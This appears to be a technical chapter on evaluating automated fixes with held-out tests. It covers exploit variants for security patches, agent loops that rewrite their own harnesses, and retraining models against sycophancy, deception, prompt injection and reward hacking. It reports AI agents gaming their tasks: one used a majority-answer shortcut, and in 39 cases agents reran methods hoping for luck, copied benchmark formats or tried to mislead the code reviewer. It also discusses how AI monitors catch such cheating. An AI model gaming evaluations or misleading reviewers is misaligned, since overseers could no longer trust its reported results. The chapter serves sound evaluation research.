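For a security hole, the development task is usually the exploit, an input that crashes the program or lets an attacker take control. A patch that blocks only this input may leave the hole open to an attacker who changes a few bytes. The natural held-out tasks are variants of the exploit that reach the same flaw.

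Suppose a program reads the length of each record from a file and copies that many bytes into a 1,000-byte buffer. The reported exploit uses a file that gives a length of 5,000. A patch that rejects lengths of 5,000 or more stops that exploit but still accepts a length of 1,001. The evaluator should test lengths just over the limit, negative lengths, and lengths so large that the program's arithmetic wraps around to a small value. If another part of the program calls the same copying code, the evaluator should also send a bad file through that part. A legitimate record of exactly 1,000 bytes should still load, since a patch that rejects every file would also stop every variant of the exploit.

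Variants are easier to generate than ordinary held-out tests because the evaluator often needs no trusted version of the program. A program should not crash or write outside its own memory, whatever it is supposed to do with a malformed file. Ye and colleagues describe a system called Opad that uses just these two rules to filter patches. It needs only a large supply of altered inputs, which fuzzing provides by changing existing inputs at random.

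These rules are weak because they do not check whether the program does anything useful. A patch that merely suppresses the crash passes both rules. So does one that shuts the program down as soon as it detects a problem, even though an attacker could then use the exploit to take a service offline at will.

ClearView patches running programs. It learns which conditions hold during normal runs and enforces them so that the program can survive an attack, which is different from removing the flaw. Qi and colleagues concluded that it successfully patched nine of the ten vulnerabilities in its evaluation, but they could say only that at least four of those patches were correct. For a server under attack, a patch that keeps it running may be good enough until someone writes a proper fix. The acceptance test should therefore depend on whether the team wants to stop the attack or remove the flaw.

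Qi and colleagues used a stricter test for RCV, a tool that helps programs survive two common kinds of crash. They tried it on 18 known vulnerabilities and found that in most cases the program went on to behave exactly as it did with the developers' own patch. This comparison needs a trusted version of the program, so it can evaluate a tool on old vulnerabilities but not a patch for a new one.

The evaluator should also look for new vulnerabilities. Some of GenProg's patches removed safety checks, which exposed programs to attacks that had not worked before. Variants of the original exploit would not reveal this, because the damage may be in a different part of the program. She needs to fuzz all the code that the patch affects, including features unrelated to the reported attack.

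### A pipeline for accepting patches

A team that receives many automated patches can put its checks in order of cost, so that the cheap ones remove most of the bad patches before anyone has to read them. For a new bug with no trusted version, the order might be as follows:

1. Run the failing test on the unpatched program, to confirm that it fails and does so for the reported reason.
2. Run the whole existing suite on the patched program, checking its actual output as well as its exit code.
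3. Delete the suspect code, as Kali would, and run the suite again. If the deletion passes, the suite is too weak to say much about the patch.
4. If there are many patches, use a trained classifier to rank them or remove the least promising.
5. Generate inputs that reach the changed code, and show a developer those on which the patched and unpatched programs differ.
6. Run the held-out tests, which someone wrote from the bug report before seeing any patch. For a security bug, include variants of the exploit.
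7. Have a person read what remains.

A rough calculation suggests how much the automatic steps help. Suppose 40 of 100 plausible patches are correct, about the same share as in Ye and colleagues' sample. Suppose also that tests of unchanged behaviour expose 19 of every 40 wrong patches, as in Yu and colleagues' results, and that the classifier correctly labels 88% of the correct patches and 88% of the wrong ones.

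| Checks | Patches left | Correct ones among them |
|---|---|---|
| Existing tests only | 100 | 40 |
| Tests of unchanged behaviour | about 72 | 40 |
| The same tests and a classifier | about 39 | about 35 |
| Tests from a trusted version, without a classifier | about 56 | about 39 |

The third row is probably too optimistic because it assumes that the classifier is just as accurate on wrong patches that pass the tests, which are likely to be the subtle ones. The classifier also discards five correct patches. That hardly matters if each bug has several candidate patches, but it could matter a lot if each has only one.

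Generating tests takes most of the machine time. It took over 87% of the total in Ye and colleagues' experiment, and running the tests on the patches took most of the rest. Reusing saved tests can help when a team has several patches for the same bug. Tests from an earlier study caught 57.5% of the overfitting patches with no extra generation time, compared with 72% for the full new set. Sending generated tests back to the repair tool takes much longer, because the tool must search for a patch again with each test. For two of Yu and colleagues' bugs, this generally took more than 13 hours for every set of tests.

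The human work is harder to reduce. Someone has to write the held-out tests, judge the differences that the generated inputs reveal, and read the surviving patches. This final reading does not reliably catch wrong patches. In an earlier study, developers found GenProg's patches as easy to maintain as human ones. Qi and colleagues point out that most of those patches only deleted code, and that there is no indication that any of the developers noticed the patches were wrong.

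When the team accepts a patch, it should add the held-out tests to the ordinary suite to catch later changes that bring the bug back. Repair tools and agents will then have access to those tests, so the next patch to the same code will need new held-out tests.

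## Held-out tasks in loops that rewrite an agent's prompts and tools

An edit to an agent's harness can affect every task the agent attempts, whereas a patch to a program usually affects only the inputs that reach the changed code. If a proposer adds a sentence to the main prompt because the agent misread one contract, that sentence is also in the prompt when the agent books a flight. An edit that helps on the development tasks can therefore do harm on almost any other task.

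Shah and Kathrotia divide a harness into four parts. The first selects what the model sees at each step, including which earlier steps to keep or shorten. The second controls how the agent proceeds, such as how many turns it may take and what happens when it repeats itself. The third turns the model's output into actions, such as shell commands and file edits. The fourth checks the work when the agent tries to stop. The loop can rewrite any of these parts while the model's weights stay fixed.

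### The loop as an algorithm

Published loops differ in detail, but most follow roughly this sequence:

1. Run the current harness on the development tasks and record what the agent does.
2. Diagnose the failures from those records.
3. Propose one or more edited harnesses.
4. Screen the edits by checking that the code runs and reading it for task-specific content.
5. Score each remaining candidate on a set of tasks.
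6. Accept the best candidate if it satisfies a rule. Otherwise keep the current harness. Return to step 1 until the budget runs out.
7. Freeze the harness, then test it and the original on tasks that played no part in the earlier steps.

Diagnosis has to separate faults in the harness from limits of the model. Shah and Kathrotia attribute a failure to the harness if the model identifies the right change but the editing tool rejects its format. If the tools work and the model still gets the subject matter wrong on every attempt, the loop should leave that failure alone, because a proposer can add little to the harness except the answer.

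Held-out tasks can enter the loop at several points, each with its own cost.

| Where held-out tasks enter | What they can do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | help to explain failures | they become development tasks |
| Screening | let a reviewer look for content that matches them | the reviewer may reveal them |
| Scoring and acceptance | block edits that help only on development tasks | more runs for every candidate, and no unbiased score afterwards |
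| Scoring saved versions after the loop ends | show when overfitting began | more runs, and too late to stop it |
| Final test | measure the finished harness | a bad edit can survive until then |

The number of runs required can determine whether every candidate is tested on held-out tasks. In the main experiment in *RRSI*, the loop scored 32 candidates, running each task twice per candidate. Scoring every candidate on 40 held-out tasks as well would have taken 2,560 more runs, or about 5 billion tokens at 2 million per run. Testing only the first and last harnesses on those tasks takes 160 runs.

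### How RRSI restrains the loop

Researchers at Google and three universities developed regularised recursive self-improvement (RRSI). Regularising a model limits how freely it can fit its data, and RRSI applies the same idea to the search for a better harness. It uses no held-out tasks until the final test. In the main experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 both did the tasks and proposed the edits.

One restriction limits how many edits a candidate may contain. In round t of T, the limit is

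b = b_min + (b_max − b_min) × ½ × (1 + cos(πt ÷ T))

converted to a whole number. In the coding experiment, it fell from four edits to one over 20 rounds. A candidate with many edits has more ways to fit quirks of the development tasks, and nobody can tell which edit changed the score. The larger early limit still lets the loop try changes that work only in combination.

The loop also records each edit, the idea behind it, and its effect on score and cost, so that the proposer does not keep retrying failed ideas. If the score has not risen by more than the noise over three rounds, one of the round's two candidates must change a part of the harness that the loop has not yet changed.

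Before scoring, an AI critic reads the changed code and rejects candidates that contain task names, answers or other details specific to the development benchmark. This prevents a candidate from getting a high score by leaking answers. The proposer may name tasks when explaining an edit, but not in the edit itself. In the coding run, the critic screened 38 candidates and rejected one outright, because the edit changed a different part of the harness from the one declared. The run therefore provides little evidence about how well the critic catches task-specific content.

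The acceptance rule starts from a measure of noise, δ. The researchers scored the unchanged harness several times and used the spread of its scores. For coding, δ was 3 passes out of 178 runs, or 1.7 points. A candidate must first satisfy

score ≥ best score so far − δ

which stops the harness from getting steadily worse through many small losses. If the candidate beats the current harness by more than δ, it must also satisfy

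increase in tokens ≤ β₀ + β₁ × gain in score

For coding, this allows 10% more tokens plus 25% for each extra pass. A candidate that gained 7 passes could therefore use up to 185% more tokens. The loop accepted one that used 130% more. If the gain is within δ, a coding candidate gets no credit for it and must either save tokens or add a kind of component that no accepted edit has used. In the first round, the loop rejected a candidate that gained 3 passes and used 26% more tokens.

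This rule guards against lucky runs but not against overfitting to the tasks, because an edit that overfits the 89 coding tasks consistently scores higher on them across reruns. The rule also only partly protects against the bias from picking the best of many candidates, because δ does not grow with the number of candidates.

The last restriction is pruning. If the loop has tried changes to a kind of component but none has raised the score in the past four or five rounds, it prompts the proposer to delete the unproductive additions. Without this step, a loop that judges changes only by score would not favor removing harmless additions.

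### The same benchmark and three others

The fullest comparison uses Harvey LAB, a set of legal tasks in which an agent reads a folder of documents and writes files such as memos. An AI judge marks the agent's work on each task against 20 to 100 criteria. The researchers used 120 tasks for development and held out 40.

They also tested the finished harnesses on three benchmarks that were not used in the search. JobBench contains tasks from many professions. GDPval measures how often judges prefer the agent's work to a human expert's, and APEX-Agents puts the agent in a simulated office with mail, calendars and spreadsheets. Four earlier methods started from the same harness and used the same model, development tasks and number of candidates. Scores are percentages.

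| Harness | 120 development tasks | 40 held-out tasks | JobBench | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 36.0 | 48.8 | 34.2 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 37.1 | 49.1 | 35.7 | 40.6 |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 37.2 | 47.2 | 33.1 | 39.2 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 35.2 | 47.0 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| HarnessX | 91.8 | 89.1 | 36.3 | 48.5 | 34.3 | 39.7 |
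| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 40.7 | 52.3 | 37.9 | 43.6 |

Every method improved by 1.6 to 2.3 points on the 40 held-out legal tasks. An evaluator with only that test would have rated Meta-Harness and RRSI equally. But on the other three benchmarks, RRSI gained about 4 points, Meta-Harness gained about 1, HarnessX stayed level, and AHE and TTHE scored lower than before.

The gap between the development and held-out legal tasks would have helped a little, but only after allowing for differences in difficulty between the two sets. The starting harness already had a gap of 2.5 points, so the held-out tasks were probably harder. Meta-Harness widened the gap to 3.8 points, while RRSI narrowed it to 1.3.

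The finished harnesses suggest why the legal split was such a weak test. Meta-Harness added a 730-word working method that largely restated how Harvey LAB grades its tasks. The 40 held-out tasks are graded in the same kind of way, so the method helps on them too, although it names no task. TTHE added about 8,500 words of instructions, roughly 1,000 of which apply only to marked-up versions of a source document. RRSI accepted four edits, which make the agent check its work before finishing. Three of these edits read the finished files back and report problems, such as a source value that appears in none of the files.

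These explanations are plausible, but the researchers arrived at them by reading the harnesses after seeing the scores. Rerunning the benchmarks without Meta-Harness's working method would test the explanations directly.

An AI judge also marks JobBench, GDPval and APEX-Agents, so RRSI might have learned to get higher scores from AI judges in general without doing better work. The engineering results are evidence against this, because simulators and other fixed programs grade those tasks. After development on 61 design tasks, the score on a separate benchmark, Frontier-Eng, rose from 17.7 to 22.0. For coding, the score rose from 74.2 to 80.2 on the development benchmark and from 82.0 to 83.8 on SWE-bench Verified.

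The researchers also switched off the restrictions in groups and repeated the legal experiment.

| Version | 120 development tasks | 40 held-out tasks | Mean of the other three benchmarks | Tokens per run (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Restrictions on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
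| Restrictions on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All restrictions | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unrestricted loop scored higher than RRSI on the development tasks (92.8 against 90.5) but lower on the other benchmarks (40.3 against 43.6). Both groups of restrictions seem to help, though the experiment does not separate the effects of the edit limit, the critic and the pruning.

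### How far to trust the comparison

RRSI's developers also ran the earlier methods they compared it with, so they could have unintentionally set up their own method better. The comparison covered only the legal tasks and the three related benchmarks, whereas AHE was designed for coding agents.

*RRSI* reports 95% intervals for RRSI's gain over the starting harness, calculated by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. All nine intervals exclude zero. On the 40 held-out legal tasks, for example, the gain was 2.3 points (interval 0.9 to 3.8). The researchers also repeated each main search, and the repeats averaged 43.7 on the other three benchmarks, compared with 43.6 the first time.

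The four earlier methods and the versions with fewer restrictions have no intervals or repeat searches. RRSI's 3-point lead over Meta-Harness is large compared with the difference between RRSI's own two searches, but Meta-Harness's results may vary more. AHE's half-point loss could easily be chance.

The intervals look odd. In all nine, the upper limit is further from the estimate than the lower limit, whereas resampling tasks normally gives a roughly centred interval. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is equivalent to 9 tasks out of 500. With one run per task, the paired formula gives a standard error of at least 0.6 points, so the lower limit should be about 0.6 points or below, not the reported 1.1. Several runs per task could explain a narrower interval, but the lower limits still warrant some caution.

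The harness that RRSI developed for coding with Gemini 3.5 Flash also raised the score of a smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, from 11.2 to 14.6. But this test reused the 89 development tasks rather than new ones, and the gain is equivalent to three of them.

### A gate in every round

Unlike RRSI, Self-Harness, another such loop, uses held-out tasks in every round. According to Shah and Kathrotia, it accepts an edit only if the edit improves results on the training tasks and causes no regression on a validation split. This check can stop an overfitted edit before later edits build on it.

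A small gate is often wrong, though. Suppose it has 40 tasks and a typical edit changes the result on about four of them. An edit that makes no difference on average will score lower by chance about 40% of the time, and the gate will reject it. An edit that lowers the true pass rate by 5 points has about a one-in-five chance of showing no loss, so several such edits could get through over 20 rounds. Tolerating small losses would keep more harmless edits but also let in more harmful ones.

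*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* has both a gate in every round and a separate final test. Its agents control a two-armed robot, and the loop edits their prompt and a shared library of skills. A candidate edit passes the gate if average success rises across the 22 tasks and no task loses more than one success on its five fixed starting conditions. The loop then merges the edits that passed and tests the result in the same way, since edits that work separately can conflict.

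In the final test, on ten new starting conditions per task, the success rate rose from 28.6% after the first round to 95.0% after the fifteenth. The researchers had fixed the tasks and success criteria before practice began. But people decided when practice should end, and the result comes from a single improvement run.

Scoring the saved versions afterwards also exposed a weakness in the gate. Between rounds 5 and 6, nut assembly fell from 10 successes out of 10 to 3, and lifting with two arms fell from 9 to 2. Improvements on other tasks kept the total almost unchanged, at 172 out of 220 in round 5 and 171 in round 6. Nut assembly had succeeded on all five development starts in round 5, so the gate should have required about four out of five from the next version. A system with a true success rate of 30% would pass that test about 3% of the time. With 22 tasks and 15 rounds, a lucky pass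 is possible, but the revised skills may also have overfitted to the five fixed starts.

Four of the 22 tasks provide a more demanding test because the loop never analysed their failures or proposed edits to fix them. Their combined successes rose from 8 to 38 out of 40. The gate did use their results, so they were validation tasks, not a final test. A separate task, grasping a plate, also supplied no feedback. The system succeeded in 10 out of 10 trials on it in rounds 10 and 11, but later fell to 6 out of 10. After general calibration, the finished system also completed all 30 trials on a physical robot, ten for each of three tasks.

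### A confirmation before keeping an edit

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents*, used reserved tasks less often. Their agent is a 27-billion-parameter language model that does household tasks in a text-based simulation. It edits its own weights instead of its prompts or tools, but the loop has nearly the same steps. Between stretches of work, the agent examines its record, writes an edit and compares its performance on practice tasks with and without the edit.

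The agent could request all but 300 of the 3,553 practice tasks. When it thought it had a good edit, it could ask for one confirmation on 256 of those 300. It could keep the edit only if the targeted failure had clearly become less common and the share of completed tasks had not clearly fallen. The final test used other tasks, each with 48 new random seeds.

In four sessions the agent kept one edit, made after it found that about a third of its practice steps were wasted because its reply reached a 512-token limit before naming an action. In another session, an edit seemed to increase the number of completed tasks in the agent's own tests, though never by more than two standard errors. The confirmation did not support the gain, so the agent withdrew that edit.

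Fan and colleagues fixed the final tasks, the seeds and the main statistical test in advance. They also set a significance level for each of five measures before looking at that measure's data.

| Measure | Original agent | After the edit | Significance level fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 41.6% | 45.2% | 0.01 |
| Tasks completed within 40 steps | 36.5% | 40.0% | 0.005 |
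| Steps without an action | 45.9% | 39.5% | 0.001 |
| Tokens per episode | 15,100 | 13,900 | 0.001 |
| Steps per episode | 38.5 | 37.2 | 0.005 |

Completed tasks rose by 3.6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 5.2, and all five p-values were below 0.0001. In rooms that never appeared in practice, completions rose by 4.4 points. The five measures are not five separate successes, because they all concern one edit and overlap heavily: fewer wasted steps would tend to improve the other four.

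The confirmation was large enough for its purpose but too small to measure the change in completed tasks. Wasted steps fell by 6.3 points in the confirmation and by 6.4 in the final test. But in the final test, 15.5% of paired episodes changed from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure, a net gain of about 3.6 points. At those rates, 256 pairs would give a standard error of about 3.3 points, nearly as large as the gain. A gate can check for serious harm with far fewer runs than a final test needs to measure a modest improvement.

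Every final task kept the 512-token limit and the same form of prompt, so the results do not show whether the edit would help an agent with a longer limit. A longer limit alone might have removed much of the failure. As with the shared marking scheme in Harvey LAB, testing on new tasks cannot show that a fix depends on something all the tasks have in common.

### No held-out scores until the end

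Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, removes the score gate and accepts an edit after a few engineering checks, including a complete run with a mock model. One model both does the tasks and rewrites its own harness, which starts at 49 lines of code. Each round uses 12 new tasks from each of five benchmarks, so the first five rounds never repeat a development task. The number of lines the agent may add falls from 500 to 100 over those rounds.

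Fresh tasks reduce the risk of fitting old ones, but without a score gate, edits that make the harness worse can be kept. On held-out tasks from the same five benchmarks, two models gained about 5 points, and a third gained 1.9 points, with an interval that included zero. A fourth, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored lower than it had with its starting harness. A gate might have rejected at least one of the edits responsible, though with few tasks it could also have rejected some useful ones.

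Xu also tested the harness from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that gained 5 points, on five other benchmarks. The average gain was about 12.5 points, but most of that came from BrowseComp-Plus, and scores on the other four stayed close to where they started. The average alone could therefore give the false impression that the harness had improved broadly.

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *ModularRSI*, kept whole benchmarks for the final test. They built 2,000 development tasks from outside sources and removed those that closely resembled tasks in the test benchmarks. The agent evolves five parts of the harness separately, then combines them. Each edit must pass a program check, a review for task-specific content and a run on two tasks from the current batch. Running two tasks can expose a crash but gives almost no evidence that the edit generalises, and the agent that wrote the edit also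 reviews it.

Wu and colleagues ran the search once with 120 terminal tasks and once with 120 software repair tasks, then tested both harnesses on both kinds of benchmark.

| Development tasks | SWE-bench Verified | TerminalBench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 73.40% | 47.57% |
| Terminal tasks | 75.80% | 52.43% |
| Software repair tasks | 76.40% | 49.44% |

Each harness gained most on the benchmark that resembled its development tasks, but both also improved on the other benchmark. This is roughly the pattern in SelfImprove-Bench, where gains became less common on more distant tasks. The smallest gain here, on TerminalBench after development on repair tasks, amounts to only 5 more successes in 267 runs.

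A loop with enough tasks can have both a validation set for its gate and a separate final test set. If there are too few tasks for both, the evaluator can restrict the loop in other ways, as RRSI does, and reserve the held-out tasks for the final test. She should also save every version so that she can review them if the final score is poor, although she would then need new tasks to measure the version she chose.

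### Whether the gain comes from extra computation

An edited harness may score higher simply because it lets the agent work for longer. A final check, another search or a second attempt uses more tokens and may help on held-out tasks without repairing any particular fault. *RRSI* cites recent work, including Ding and colleagues and *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, which finds that apparent improvements can come from fitting particular tasks or using more computation rather than from a mechanism that is useful elsewhere.

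RRSI's results don't rule out the objection. Its finished harness used 2.42 million tokens per run on the legal development tasks, 55% more than the starting harness, and the researchers accept that part of the gain comes from this extra computation. The objection is also plausible because the edits send the agent back to check its work.

Extra tokens alone cannot explain the results, however. The unrestricted loop produced a harness that used 3.80 million tokens per run and scored 40.3 on the other three benchmarks. AHE's harness used 3.82 million and scored 39.2. RRSI scored 43.6 with far fewer, so how the agent uses its tokens also matters.

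The missing comparison is with the starting harness, given the same 2.42 million tokens and a simple way to use them. It could, for example, prompt the agent to review its files once more before finishing, or run some tasks twice and choose the better result without access to the grades. If that version also scored about 43.6, there would be little reason to credit RRSI's particular edits. If it scored about 40, the edits probably make better use of the extra tokens than the simple method does. The evaluator should also measure token use on the held-out benchmarks, because an extra check may use many more tokens on some tasks than on others.

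Fan and colleagues answer the objection more strongly, because their edited agent completed more tasks with about 8% fewer tokens per episode. More computation during the tasks therefore cannot explain the gain. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* limited each episode to 30 model turns and 12 visual observations. These limits cap the extra work, but a later version may still use more of its allowance than an earlier one. The largest improvement, from 43.2% to 73.6% in one round, followed a prompt change that made the agent track its remaining budget and stop asking repeatedly for new observations.

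Wu and colleagues compared their method with Meta-Harness and AHE using matched search budgets. Their method scored 52.43% on TerminalBench 2.0, against 49.44% for Meta-Harness and 49.81% for AHE. The matched budgets make it less likely that their method won by trying more edits, although the differences are only 7 or 8 successes in 267 runs. But one finished harness could still use more tokens per task than another.

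Someone who only wants a better agent may be happy for it to use more compute on extra checking. But for a held-out test to show whether an edit removed the cause of a failure, the evaluator needs to compare the edited agent with a simpler harness that can use just as much compute.

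## Held-out benchmarks for fixes to a model's behaviour

Retraining can stop a model from flattering its users or lying under pressure. Nobody can check the new weights directly, so an evaluator has to assess the fix from the model's answers on benchmarks, which are sets of prompts with a rule or an AI judge to score the answers.

### Methods developed on one dataset

Wen and colleagues' agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong one for future systems whose work people cannot fully check. The agents developed their leading methods on a set of chat tasks, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how those methods performed outside that set. It measures performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the headroom closed with the weak model's score as the baseline.

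A PGR of 1 means the strong model does as well as it would after training on correct answers. Two human researchers spent seven days on four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of combined agent time.

Anthropic tested the agents' two best methods on maths and coding tasks that were not used in the search. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. If Anthropic had tested only on maths, both methods would have seemed to generalise.

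Anthropic used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4 on its production system and found no statistically significant improvement. The trial covered only one method and used a simple score, so it could have missed a real gain. But Anthropic also says the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and datasets they are given, and suggests letting them test on several datasets during the search.

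Held-out data would not have exposed every shortcut. One agent working on maths noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak model and told the strong one to choose that answer. This broke the rules of the task, but it was not overfitting and would probably work on unseen maths problems too. Anthropic had to detect and disqualify it by other means.

### Several visible benchmarks at once

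In August 2026, Chen and colleagues reported experiments that gave agents more variety from the start. For each of ten faults in a model's behaviour, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, trying to correct the fault in a small open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each training run could take about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents could not train the model on answers from a stronger one, so any gain had to come from their method.

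The agents saw scores from three to five benchmarks per fault, and one more was held out. The percentages below are the winning methods' combined scores on the visible benchmarks.

| Fault | Visible headroom closed | Held-out benchmark | What is different about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) | 26% | SYCON-Bench | repeated pushback over several turns |
| Jailbreaks (obeying disguised harmful requests) | 67% | StrongREJECT | an unseen kind of disguise |
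| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | InjecAgent | an agent that uses tools |
| Power seeking | 41% | other MACHIAVELLI games | unseen text adventures |
| Deception | 82% | DeceptionBench | a new incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | 40% | SummEdits | checking summaries |
| Social bias | 60% | scenes using WinoBias occupations | two-person scenes, new jobs |
| Privacy violation | 57% | part of PrivaCI-Bench | a different regulation |
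| Reward hacking | 96% | MACHIAVELLI, reward against ethics | text adventures |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | SciQ | science questions |

The combined score is the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each visible benchmark:

score = (c₁ × c₂ × … × c_k)^(1/k)

A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the headroom on three benchmarks scores 40%, although the ordinary average is 57%. If any benchmark stays at or below its starting level, the score is zero, so an agent cannot win by fitting one benchmark and ignoring the rest.

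This protection depends on how different the benchmarks are. The jailbreak set disguises harmful requests with a string of odd characters, a role-play or a rewording. However, all three visible benchmarks for deception come from one source, MASK.

The winning method for deception is an example of such a fix. The small model knew that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but if a passage said it was Sydney and asked the model to continue, the model continued from the error. Training it to ignore the passage would also teach it to ignore legitimate instructions. The agent instead built pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. These pairs serve the same purpose as the no-change tasks near the edge of a fix, except that the agent used them in training.

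### The hidden benchmark and the final test

Chen and colleagues required a held-out benchmark to involve the same mechanism but a different distribution. They applied the first criterion narrowly, treating lying under pressure as a different mechanism from lying on instruction.

Most of the hidden benchmarks are out-of-distribution, meaning they come from a different source than the visible ones. For power seeking and privacy, the researchers held out part of a source that also supplied visible tests, so those two checks are less demanding.

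The hidden data was stored under an operating-system user account that only the evaluator could read. It is less clear whether the agents knew a hidden benchmark existed. According to the main text, their briefing never mentioned it, but the briefing template in the appendix includes a note that generalisation would be retested on an unseen benchmark. The agents may therefore have expected a check without knowing what it was.

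For all ten faults, the top method on the visible leaderboard beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If every comparison had been a coin toss, that would happen about once in 1,024 studies. This is good evidence that the methods as a group generalise. It is weaker evidence about any one fault, since a method could beat the untrained model by a small margin or by luck.

The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen method's score on it is probably a little too high. If three methods are equally good and their scores have independent standard errors of 3.5 points, the best score will be about 3 points too high on average.

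The final test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An AI auditor invents a scenario and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. An AI judge rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10 (worst). The retrained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also audited weaker methods for two of the faults, with 100 conversations per method.

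| Position on the visible leaderboard | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| About the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement in the audits came in the bottom half of the leaderboard. The gains on visible benchmarks beyond that point may have been partly overfitting, but the researchers point out that small models may have a limit to how safe they can become, or that the audit score may be improving too slowly to detect by comparing only four methods. The lowest-ranked method had a positive visible score, yet its model was more dishonest in the audits than the untrained model.

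The agents' methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers submitted ideas for. But the researchers had up to eight hours per idea and could not revise it after seeing a score, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150. The comparison used the visible benchmarks, where the agents' advantage matters most.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on this data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had made more than 50 attempts to raise this same Petri score, so the 65% is a development score. A fresh test might put the two models further apart.

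### Costs that the capability check could miss

Each method also had to pass a check on general abilities. The check used 300 questions from MMLU, 200 school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly. A method failed only if its 95% interval on one of these benchmarks lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

All ten winning methods passed the check, but all ten lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Ten falls out of ten is as unlikely by chance as ten gains out of ten on the held-out benchmarks, so the loss is probably real. In the web version of the study, Chen and colleagues say the methods "largely" preserve general capability, which fits the evidence better than the unqualified claim in the paper's abstract.

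Testing both models on the same prompts and comparing their answers one by one would have been more sensitive. Suppose the retrained model fails 25 prompts that the original passed and passes 5 that the original failed. Its score falls by 10 points, and the paired standard error is about 2.6 points, so a paired comparison would easily detect the loss.

A model can also look safer by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. When the agents worked on ten faults at once in a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety headroom by the researchers' combined measure, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check closed 22%. Of the 73 submissions rejected in that run, 69 failed the check for excessive refusals.

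A held-out benchmark made up only of harmful requests cannot detect this kind of symptom suppression.

### Thirty-nine attempts to cheat

An AI monitor read the agents' full records afterwards, including their reasoning, and a second model reviewed anything suspicious. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, the training data imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer who approved the code. Some cases belong to more than one group.

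Only one of the 39, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and the researchers reported none of them as a winning method. A held-out benchmark is a good defence against reruns, because luck on the visible benchmarks does not carry over. It also gives some protection against copied formats if its own format is different.

The count covers only the cheating that the monitor could recognise. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most cases, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal attempts to cheat, but warns that future models' reasoning may not. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

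### One hidden benchmark can pass a narrow fix

Chen and colleagues gave one group of agents a single prompt-injection benchmark to find out whether the variety of visible benchmarks mattered. They then retrained the winning method from its source code and tested it on the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Use in this experiment | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Open Prompt Injection | development | 70.9% |
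| Tensor Trust (two benchmarks) | unseen | −11.9% and 2.0% |
| InjecAgent | unseen | 69.4% |

The paper discusses the first three figures and concludes that the method was specific to the surface of one benchmark. The 69.4% appears only as a label on a chart of four benchmarks. The text accounts for the other three labels, so this one must belong to InjecAgent, which the researchers had chosen as the hidden test for prompt injection in the main study.

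This method would therefore have passed their own held-out test, since its development and held-out results differed by only 1.5 points. Either Tensor Trust benchmark would have shown the method's limits. The main study's scoring rule would have too, because the fall on one of those benchmarks would have reduced the geometric mean to zero. In this case, the variety among the visible benchmarks was a better safeguard than the hidden benchmark.

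The result on InjecAgent also makes the paper's conclusion look too strong, because a method that works on a tool-using agent does more than fit the surface features of Open Prompt Injection. The method may work on InjecAgent because both benchmarks hide an instruction in material the model is processing, whereas Tensor Trust collects attacks that players wrote in an online game. It may have fixed one weakness properly without addressing another. In that case, the suite covers more than one mechanism, and a good score on InjecAgent is still not evidence that the model resists prompt injection in general.

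This experiment was a single run, but the researchers repeated it on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents worked on HarmBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, with one benchmark per team. They proposed 1,188 methods, of which the evaluator scored 453 and accepted 405. The median agent's best method closed 69.3% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24.2% on JailbreakBench and 79.2% on StrongREJECT.

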